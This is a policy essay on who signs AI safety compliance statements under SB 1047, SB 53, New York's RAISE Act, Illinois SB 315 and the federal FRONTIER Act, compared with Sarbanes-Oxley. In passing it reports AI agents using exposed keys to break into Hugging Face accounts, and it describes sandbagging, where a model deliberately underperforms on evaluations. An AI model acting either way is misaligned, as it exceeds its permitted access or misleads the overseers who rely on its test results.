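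The first item the bill required in the statement was an assessment of the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, along with the outcome of the developer's pre-release assessment. This mostly meant passing on results, but it was useful because it put them in front of the person who signed and recorded what the company believed about its model on a given date.

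The second item was less usual. The company had to assess the risk that following its protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. If a protocol relied on a filter to block questions about biological weapons, and testers could get round the filter after a few days of effort, the officer would have had to report the weakness even if staff had followed every step. But he would have had a motive to play it down. Calling the remaining risk serious would have come close to conceding that the model posed an unreasonable risk, in which case the company should not have released it. Most statements would probably have admitted some risk and called it low.

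The third item described how the signing officer had verified compliance. It had to cover the materials the officer reviewed, the testing or other evaluation that supported the statement, and the contact details of any third parties the officer relied on. The June text did not include this item and instead let the Frontier Model Division ask for other useful information.

Of the three, this one would have done the most to make the signature meaningful. A chief technology officer who had read only a two-page briefing would have had to say so or lie about a simple fact. If he wrote that he had read a test report of 3 May on the final version of the model, an investigator could get the report and check which version it covered. An investigator could also telephone the third parties. The bill would have required developers to keep records of their tests, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat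 them, until five years after the model left commercial or public use.

However, the bill only required the officer to describe the process. It did not specify how much the officer had to read or require sub-certifications from the managers below him, so an honest description of a thin process would have satisfied it. The hope must have been that few officers would want to put a thin process in writing.

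### When the statement was due

Section 22603(h) also required the developer to file a statement for each new model within 30 days of first releasing it, or of first using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Use inside the company counted. If a developer's engineers began using a new model to write ordinary company software on 1 March and the company released it to the public in May, the statement would have been due by 31 March.

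The Attorney General could have received the officer's statement a month after the model went into use, and nothing in the bill required his approval. Filing late meant the officer could include what the company had learned in the first weeks of use. But he would also be signing after the company had committed itself, when it would be most awkward to discover that it had skipped a step.

Later versions of the same model did not need their own 30-day statement if they counted as derivatives. If the company in the example had spent $12 million training the model further with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and released the new version in June, the original statement would have been enough until the next yearly one. With 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the new version would have been a new covered model with its own deadline. Developers can change a model's behaviour a good deal with far less computing than that,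 so the officer's statement could have been out of date well before the next one was due.

### The statement beside section 302

| | Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley | SB 1047 as enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Chief executive and chief financial officer | One officer: the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Timing | With every quarterly and annual report | Yearly, and within 30 days of a model's first use or release |
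| Recipient | The SEC and the public | The Attorney General |
| Main content | The report is accurate, and the officers have evaluated the controls | The company has met its safety duties |
| Limited to the signer's knowledge | Yes, as to the report's accuracy | No |
| How the signer checked | No description needed | Materials, tests and third parties |
| Whether following the rules is enough | No assessment needed | Assessment required |
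| Flaws in controls | The signers tell the auditors and the audit committee | No such duty on the signer |
| Penalty for the signer | Criminal penalties under section 906, for a separate certification | None in the bill |

Two of SB 1047's items have no real counterpart in section 302. An officer of a listed company does not have to disclose what he read or whom he consulted when he evaluated the controls. He also does not have to estimate the chance that the accounts will mislead investors even though the company followed the accounting rules. The clause on fair presentation comes closest to this second item, but it does not require him to explain how the presentation might turn out to be unfair.

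The choice of signer is harder to judge. A chief technology officer is more likely than a chief executive to understand the tests, but may also run the teams that built the model and want it released, and can't overrule a superior. Under SB 1047, a chief executive could have had a subordinate sign every year and still claimed ignorance, a defense that Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to remove.

The bill included some of the supporting requirements that make section 302 work. It required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance. The auditor's annual report replaced the certificate before release that had been planned in June. The report had to list any breaches found and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The lead auditor had to sign it. This resembles the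 auditor's attestation under section 404(b), and it would have given the Attorney General something to compare with the officer's account. The developer had to publish the audit report with limited redactions, but not the officer's statement.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to run an anonymous channel through which employees could report violations. At least once a quarter, developers would have had to share the reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors whose own conduct was not in question. A chief technology officer who signed the statement after a year of these reports would have found it difficult to claim that he did not know about the reported violations. The rules against retaliation would also have covered corporate officers, so an officer who refused to sign and took his reasons to the Attorney General would have had some legal protection.

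### What a false statement would have cost

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing power to train a model, about the minimum for a newly trained model to fall under the bill. In 2026 the developer's chief technology officer states that staff tested whether the final version could help with biological weapons. He knows that they tested only an earlier version. Nobody is harmed, and a year later a former employee tells the Attorney General that the statement was false.

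The large penalty in section 22606 would not have applied, because it covered only violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could have argued that an untested model in public use was such a threat, but he would probably have lost if later tests found the model harmless. The penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation ($10 million in this case) and up to 30 percent for a later one ($30 million).

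Even if people had been hurt, penalizing a false statement would not have been simple, because the violation had to cause the harm, and harm usually comes from the missing safeguard rather than the document that conceals its absence. The false statement would have been more useful as evidence in a claim for punitive damages, which SB 1047 allowed. California law generally permits these against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing or approved it, and a false statement signed by an officer is strong evidence of that.

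The August amendments also limited the 10 percent penalty to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Under the June text, a court could have imposed it for any violation from 2026 on. The amendments therefore removed both the officer's exposure to perjury and most of the company's exposure for false statements that led to no harm or imminent risk. Most false statements would have been of this kind, since catastrophes are rare. THE Journal reported that the amended bill replaced perjury with civil penalties for false statements to the authorities, but the enrolled text specifies no amount for a harmless false statement by an officer.

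SB 1047 was stricter with auditors than with the officer. It expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, and it set civil penalties for doing so whether or not anyone was harmed. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts these penalties at $50,000 per violation. The bill had no matching provision for the officer. In the example, an outside auditor who repeated the officer's lie, knowing it was false, could have been fined under the bill, although the officer could not.

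The Attorney General could still have asked a court to declare that the company had broken the law, which would at least have embarrassed the company, and to award him legal costs. He could also have sought an order to correct the statement, though Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but a judge would probably not have used that phrase to impose a fine that the same section reserved for cases of harm.

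That leaves the general law, which the bill expressly preserved. Section 22607 also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol where they violated California's competition law or any other state law. The most obvious such law is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and fraudulent business practices and lets the Attorney General sue without showing that anyone was harmed. It applies to companies and to individuals who took part. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and one false statement a year is one violation, or perhaps a few, so the total would be trivial for a frontier developer.

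Criminal law is a greater threat. Calvin writes that the statements would conform with "existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", but doesn't name the law. He probably had in mind section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false instrument for filing in a public office. The section is best known for its use against forged property deeds, and courts have disagreed about what counts as an instrument. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a state appeals court applied it to false fishing records that a boat operator had to file with the state, which suggests that a compulsory safety filing could qualify too. A prosecutor would first have had to persuade a court that the statement was an instrument, which would have been unnecessary if the officer had signed under penalty of perjury.

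The chief technology officer in the example would therefore have run a real risk of prosecution, because he knew his statement was false. The bill's supporters could fairly say that the August amendments had not made it lawful to lie to the Attorney General. An officer who signed without checking would have been much safer, because Section 115 requires knowledge. The rule that treats an unchecked assertion like a known falsehood belongs to perjury law, which no longer applied. His remaining risk would have been the description of how he had verified compliance, which he could not have completed honestly without revealing that he had checked very little.

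### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reported that he signed all the other AI bills it had written about from that session.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. He also wanted regulation to rest on better evidence about what AI systems could do. Afterwards he convened experts to work on a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

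Newsom's veto message did not discuss the officer's statement. His objection to the size threshold affects it only indirectly, because the threshold decided which companies' officers would have to sign. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, which suggests that he did not object to requiring a signature. The perjury clause had been removed from the bill about six weeks before the veto, so the veto does not show whether he would have accepted a statement backed by a criminal penalty.

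## Who signs under the AI laws and proposals since SB 1047

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's next bill on frontier AI. It requires no signatures. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires an outside auditor's signature, and a federal bill of the same month would add a second outside signature for the largest companies. None of the three requires an officer of the developer to vouch for the company's safety work. New York may eventually require this, because lawmakers there have proposed an officer's certification and the state's regulator can write its own rules.

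### California's ban on false statements

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The company issues all these documents in its own name.

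The law forbids false statements but doesn't require a signed one. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It isn't limited to official filings, so it probably applies to blog posts and to interviews in which the chief executive speaks for the company.

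The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, even for a lie that harmed nobody. SB 1047 specified no fine for a lie that led to no harm or imminent risk.

The California Legislature made an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that said it was following its framework, and believed this without checking, would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The exception therefore leaves companies some reason to check before they make such statements, which is much of what supporters want from an officer's signature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

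The law's weakness is its penalties. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company subject to it, and an executive who approved the false statement owes nothing under this law. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but they owe nothing for violating it because the section on penalties covers only large developers.

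SB 53 keeps a version of SB 1047's anonymous reporting channel, with its quarterly reports to officers and directors. The officers receive the kind of information that would make a certification useful, but they don't have to certify anything based on it.

### New York's regulator and the proposed second act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. They brought the act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

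The main difference for signatures is the regulator. The amended act creates an office with power to make rules inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That department already requires banks and insurers to file a signed yearly certification about their cybersecurity, so it is familiar with such certifications. It could try to add an officer's signature to its AI forms without a new statute. A developer might then sue, arguing that the legislature never authorised a new personal duty, and it is hard to tell who would win.

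The most obvious place for a signature is the disclosure statement, which a large developer must file with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. Anyone who signed it would be vouching only for those details. The penalties for false statements elsewhere under the act are similar to California's. When Hochul signed the act, her office announced that the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

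The proposed second RAISE Act would settle the matter by statute, with fines of $3 million a day for violations, according to PYMNTS. Its certification of filings seems closer to section 302 than to SB 1047, since the officer would vouch that a document is true, not that the company met every duty. The difference may be small in practice, because if a company states in a filing that its staff followed the safety framework, the officer who certifies the filing also vouches for their conduct.

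### Illinois and the auditor's signature

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, later than some early accounts suggested.

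The lead auditor signs the audit report, "certifying the results of the audit". The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main section, and describe and explain any material deviations. That section includes a ban, almost identical to California's, on false statements. An Illinois auditor should therefore check whether the company did its safety work and whether it told the truth about it.

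The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has designated senior staff to implement its duties and given them enough power to do so. So the auditor has to identify the people who could sign a certification and judge whether they are in a position to know what they would be certifying. The act does not require these staff to put anything in writing.

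The auditor's report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either asks for the report itself, the developer may still make the redactions the act permits, for instance to protect trade secrets or security, so an official could know that the auditor signed the report without being able to read all of it.

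A developer that makes a false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Illinois General Assembly set no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although SB 1047 would have fined auditors for knowing misrepresentations. An Illinois auditor who lied would risk liability under general fraud law and the loss of other clients. A developer that gives false information in its disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day until it corrects the error. As in New York, that document covers little beyond identity, ownership and contacts, and the agency decides its form.

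### Two outside signatures in the FRONTIER Act

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would divide compliance audits and broader assessments between two kinds of outside reviewer. The audit would apply to "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years. "Very large" developers, with $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would face both the audit and the broader assessment. Like every bill of the current Congress, the act will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law by then.

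The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Once a year a third party would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. The developer would publish a redacted copy and send it to the US Attorney General, to any state attorneys general who had opted in, and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

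For the broader assessment, a very large developer would hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate, which under the bill means that they keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften the text before the government saw it.

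The IVO's lead partner would sign each report and certify that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the work;
- it has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them;
- the assessment followed the regulations.

This text is stricter than the one chief executives sign under section 302, because it does not qualify the claim of accuracy with a phrase such as "to my knowledge". It also covers work the partner's own staff may not have done. An IVO could hire a specialist laboratory to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, but would remain fully responsible for the result. Still, the partner would not be certifying that the model was safe, since an accurate report might conclude that it was dangerous.

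#### What "material weakness" means here

Each IVO report would have to list any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in the developer's control of catastrophic risk. "Material weakness" comes from Sarbanes-Oxley practice, but the bill does not define the term, grade flaws by severity or attach any special consequence to a material weakness. The Under Secretary could define it by regulation.

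The incentives would also differ, because managers who grade accounting flaws prefer the lower grade, while an IVO would have a reason to list many flaws. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model it had verified fell short of acceptable risk control, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer's failure to make the repair was to blame. A cautious IVO might protect itself by listing sixty flaws of every size. Without agreed grades, an official reading the list could easily miss the two serious ones.

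#### How the developer would answer

Suppose a very large developer receives an IVO report on 1 March. It would have until 15 March to tell the IVO in writing what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommended repairs. If it replied on the last day, the lead partner would have until 22 March to sign an opinion on whether those steps were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report containing its framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

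The post-assessment report is the closest thing in the bill to an officer's certification, because in it the company tells the government about its own safety work. The bill does not require an officer to sign that report, the framework, the transparency reports or the incident reports. The yearly registration must name three contacts. The Under Secretary would choose the registration's form, which could include a signature, but the contents would again be mostly addresses and owners.

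The bill does, unusually, provide for continued checks on the company's account after it is filed. If the IVO later decided that something in the post-assessment report was no longer accurate, or was materially misleading, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. An outsider with access to the company's records would therefore keep checking the statement, whereas an officer's certificate covers only its accuracy on the day he signs it.

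#### What a false statement would cost under the bill

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only the transparency report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate or to convey a false impression. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little, because a company can hardly act in good faith when it states something it knows to be inaccurate. A developer that published a false claim without checking it would probably not violate this ban, but it might have to pay a penalty in California.

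The rule for the post-assessment report is stricter, because it would penalize the company for a material misrepresentation or omission without mentioning what the company knew. In both cases the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court held that a false report remained a violation until it was corrected, a month's delay could cost the company about $30 million.

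The partner who signs an IVO's certificate faces less legal risk than its strict wording suggests. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine, so the main sanction is the loss of its licence. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

General federal law would fill part of the gap. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. It would cover both the partner and a developer's executive who had a false report sent to the Under Secretary. But without a signature, prosecutors would first have to work out which of the many people who drafted and approved the report knew it was false.

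Under the bill, individuals could go to prison only for defying a suspension order. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed others to, could receive up to ten years. Executives would not be personally liable for what the company had told the government.

#### The effect on state certifications

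The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute this clause targets. An officer's certification of safety filings would probably count as disclosure to a state. If so, the bill as written would block New York's proposed certification without creating a federal one. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws.

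### The White House Accord

The executives who signed the White House Accord in September 2026 are the kind who would sign a certification, but the Accord is a promise to the public with no penalty attached. The Federal Trade Commission could conceivably sue a company for deception if it never built the four layers of controls. The commission has sued companies over broken privacy promises, but those were promises to consumers about their own data.

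Turning the accord into a certification would take fairly little drafting. Each chief executive could write once a year to the board committee that the accord calls for, stating which controls had operated and which had failed, based on the internal checks and the outside evaluation. Adding a penalty would be hard, because a voluntary agreement cannot impose one.

### The signatures compared

| Instrument | Who signs | What the signature covers | Who receives it | What a false statement costs |
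|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Company: up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Depends on the regulator's rules and forms | Disclosure statement: identity, contacts and ownership | Department of Financial Services | Company: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Lead auditor | Results of the yearly compliance audit | The developer; a redacted copy for the state and the public | Company: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Auditor: no penalty in the act |
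| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Lead auditor | Results of the yearly compliance audit | The developer; a redacted copy for officials and the public | Auditor: no penalty in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, independent verification | IVO's lead partner | The report's accuracy, and the IVO's competence and independence | The Under Secretary and the developer | IVO: loss of licence. Company: up to $1 million a day for misrepresentation in its reply |
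| White House Accord | Company executives and the president | A promise of four layers of controls | The public | Nothing |

### Should the auditor or the officer sign?

Legislators have good reasons to prefer the auditor, as Gadinis does. An officer's pay and shares often depend on releasing the next model. An Illinois auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must also describe the methods used, which section 302 does not require of a chief executive.

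An outside assessor who works for several developers can also compare them. If four companies test the final version of each model and a fifth tests an early one, the assessor is likely to notice, while an officer at the fifth company may think its practice is normal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO judges whether the benefits of a company's product outweigh the chance of a catastrophe, and no officer of that company could be very convincing on that question.

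The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and the Illinois ban on financial interests might not stop an auditor from selling other services to a developer. The auditor can ask for every test record from the past year but can't easily tell if one is missing.

The first argument for having an officer sign is that he can correct a failure that an auditor could only report. Suppose staff skip a required test in May because a release is running late. A yearly audit might find the gap the following January, after the public has used the model for months. An officer who knew he would have to sign for the year would want to hear about it in May, when he could order the test or delay the release.

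Financial auditors also rely on officers' signatures. Before giving an opinion, an auditor must get a letter from management, normally signed by the chief executive and chief financial officer, confirming that they have handed over all relevant records and disclosed any fraud and serious control flaws they know of. If they refuse, the auditor can't give a clean opinion.

AI auditors could require the same letter without any new law. SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and in accounting those standards include the letter from management. An Illinois auditor could reasonably refuse to sign until a senior officer had confirmed in writing that the records were complete. The letter would stay in the auditor's files, but the state's ban on false statements is not limited to public ones. A lie in the letter about compliance could therefore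 cost the company up to $1 million, though the officer who signed it would owe nothing under the act.

The main objection to having both signatures is that each signer may rely on the other. The officer may sign because the auditor found no problems, when the auditor had trusted the officer's account of the records. Having them certify different things would reduce this danger. The officer could vouch for facts within his control, such as having given the auditor everything and reported every breach he knew of, and the auditor could give an opinion on whether the company complied. The extra cost should be modest, since the company has to collect the records for the audit anyway.

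On design alone, keeping both the executive's and the auditor's signatures is better than replacing one with the other. If a legislature will require only one, the auditor's is probably worth more, because an audit can uncover a problem that nobody inside the company wanted to find.

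## What an AI developer's officer could certify, and on what evidence

If the officer and the auditor are to certify different things, a legislature has to specify what the officer certifies. The officer could state that a model is safe, that the company followed its safety framework, that the controls supporting the framework worked, or that he made a specified inquiry and found no evidence to the contrary. Each of these claims is narrower and easier to check than the one before it.

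### Four statements an officer could sign

| Statement | What the officer would write | What would make it false | Who could check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | "This model poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe" | The risk was above the acceptable level when he signed | Nobody conclusively, though experts could dispute the evidence | Which uses, attackers and later versions he had in mind |
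| Compliance | "The company met every commitment in its safety framework this year" | Staff broke a commitment | A reviewer with access to records and staff | Whether the commitments were good enough |
| Controls | "These controls operated all year, with these exceptions" | A control failed and he did not list the failure | An internal auditor or outside reviewer who retests a sample | Dangers that no control addresses |
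| Inquiry | "I put these questions to these people, read these records, and learned of no breach beyond those I list" | He did not ask or read, or he left out an answer | An investigator who gets the records and questions the same people | Whatever the questions did not reach |

A careful officer would probably refuse to sign the safety statement for a frontier model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. They also report that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass a model's safeguards about half the time. Neither an accident nor a year without one would prove whether the officer had judged the risk correctly, because even an acceptable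 risk sometimes leads to harm and an unacceptable one may not.

The compliance statement has the opposite problem, because even a small lapse, such as holding a quarterly review a week late, makes it false. An officer who disregards such lapses has to decide which breaches count. Illinois lets auditors avoid this by reporting on substantial compliance and listing material deviations, and an officer's statement could do the same.

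The controls statement replaces general promises with steps that someone can confirm. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a model's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe, accurate after release. The controls include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats, and a check-in meeting after each release. A reviewer picks some controls at random and marks each as implemented or not. The officer can sign even if some controls failed, provided he lists them, as under section 302. But the safety case could still be wrong even if every control operated.

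Something close to an inquiry statement already exists, although nobody signed it. On 6 October 2026 Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins at Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee could have asked him which months the transcripts came from, how the company identified break-ins, and how often its search missed one. It would have had much less to ask about if he had said only that Anthropic's models were safe.

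The weakness of the inquiry statement is that somebody has to specify the inquiry, and an officer who writes the questions himself can make them easy.

### What makes accounts easier to certify

A chief financial officer can rely on four things that others built: a standard for what the accounts must show, a standard for controls, a threshold for which errors matter, and a profession trained to check the result. AI developers have parts of each.

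Accounting standards specify when a company may count a sale as revenue, so accountants who disagree can consult the same rules. AI laws mostly list the subjects a safety framework must address and let the developer decide what to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

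These scores call for some caution, partly because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research group that had earlier helped propose the ideal they measured the companies against. They graded written frameworks rather than staff conduct, and some of the frameworks have probably changed since. An officer could still certify compliance with a low-scoring framework if it made only a few precise promises and the company kept them.

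The wording of the frameworks is the more serious problem for a signing officer. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and several measure their own risk against what competitors have released, so a competitor's release could loosen their duties. SB 53 allows fines when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

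More precise promises seem possible, since a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The European Union comes closest to a common standard. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give its AI Office a framework that meets stated criteria for managing risk.

An officer could certify controls on better evidence in information security than in other areas. Anthropic holds an outside certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls, according to Homewood and colleagues. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, but the firms that audit against it work mainly with companies that use AI in their products, and seldom with frontier developers. No comparable standard covers how a developer tests a model for dangerous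 capabilities or decides to release it. The developer can write its own list of controls, or grade its processes on a maturity scale from "reactive" to "optimized", but it would then have written its own commitments, the controls meant to fulfil them and the test of those controls.

The largest gap is probably the lack of a threshold for deciding which lapses matter. Accountants can add up errors in dollars and compare the total with profits, but safety lapses can't be totalled this way. A skipped test may be trivial or disastrous, depending on what it would have shown. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it gives little help in judging the seriousness of a test environment that leaked or an alert that nobody followed up.

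OpenAI has had to improvise a standard for its voluntary disclosures. In its July 2026 updates on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) distinguished the compromise of a whole platform from cases in which models had used an exposed password or key to enter individual accounts. The distinction is sensible, but the company drew it in the middle of its own investigation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian committee that the company had been trying to come up with such a standard and that a mandatory rule would set clear expectations, KBC reported.

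The people who could check an officer's statement work in different kinds of firm. In 2017 the four largest accounting firms audited every company in the S&P 500 share index. Homewood and colleagues rate these firms high for experience of compliance work and low for knowledge of frontier AI. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research high for knowledge of frontier AI and low for compliance experience. These evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities but, as of 2025, had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring one firm of each kind. In August 2026 METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. It shows that specialists can reconstruct an incident in detail, but that is a different skill from judging whether a company's controls worked over a year.

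### Who would have to tell the officer what

A signing officer can't watch every test, every security check and every release decision. He needs a statement from each person responsible.

The head of evaluations could state which version her team tested, on what dates, with how much effort, and with what results. The head of security could list everyone who had access to the weights and every time a model or a person got past a barrier. The executive who approved the release could state which results he had read and what conditions he set. These would be sub-certifications, as in finance, and they would be more useful if each had to identify the records behind it.

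Some developers may struggle to find the right person to sign. Stelling and colleagues report that the frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. A developer that had to collect sub-certifications would have to settle these questions, which might be one of the more useful effects of certification.

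Signed statements from managers are weak evidence unless other evidence supports them. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four levels, with written statements by management at the most basic, alongside organisation charts and press releases. Approval emails and request tickets are better, since people create them while doing the work. Interviews with staff can reveal what the documents omit. System logs and the evaluation results themselves are the strongest evidence, but also the most sensitive, and they take the most expertise to read.

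Internal audit is supposed to check the managers' statements against these stronger records. An auditor who does not report to the head of evaluations could pick two models from the past year and check the logs to confirm that the evaluations team tested the versions the company released. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, though a company may audit more than its framework mentions.

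An officer could use an incident log to see where the controls had failed. The log should include near misses and record who decided that no action was needed, because those decisions most need a second look. Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. They also describe an OECD study of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether the controls on paper matched what happened in practice.

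Accountants rarely have to deal with as much material as an AI developer's officer would. By October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. AI models help with the review, so an officer who relied on it would be trusting some models to report the misconduct of others, and no human could read enough to confirm the result. The officer could at least ask staff to plant known incidents in the data and report how many the search found.

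Outside reviewers would come last and could test all the earlier evidence, but the officer has to know what they examined. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A careless reader could mistake a long independent report on that week for a check on the whole summer.

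People may also keep bad news out of the chain. Homewood and colleagues note that employees fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and may share in the rewards of a release. A company that records a danger and does nothing about it may also give evidence of negligence to anyone who later sues, so its lawyers have some reason to prefer short sub-certifications. Anonymous reporting helps because it gives the officer information that doesn't pass through managers.

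### Where the evidence fails

Even a diligent officer with honest managers would run into four problems.

The most basic problem with certification is that staff can't break a vague commitment. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. An officer can truthfully certify compliance whether Anthropic consults ten experts or none. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies state a condition that triggers the duty. If the framework required outside advice whenever a model came within a stated distance of a danger threshold, the officer could confirm that the company had sought it. Without such a condition, a reviewer may have to report that he can't tell whether the company complied.

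Frameworks can also change during the year. Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months, falls behind, and in June changes the promise to every six months. In December its officer certifies that the company follows its framework, which is true only of the revised version. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification or a log of changes. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it, so it is harder to make one quietly. The certification should still name each version and say when it applied.

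A test of an AI model can miss abilities the model has. Two accountants who count the cash in a safe should get the same total, but a model test shows only that the model can do at least as much as the testers got it to do. Better prompts or software tools may reveal more a month later, and some researchers worry that a model could deliberately underperform during an evaluation, which they call sandbagging. The officer can therefore certify that staff ran a particular test and got a particular score, but shouldn't certify that the model lacks the ability being tested.

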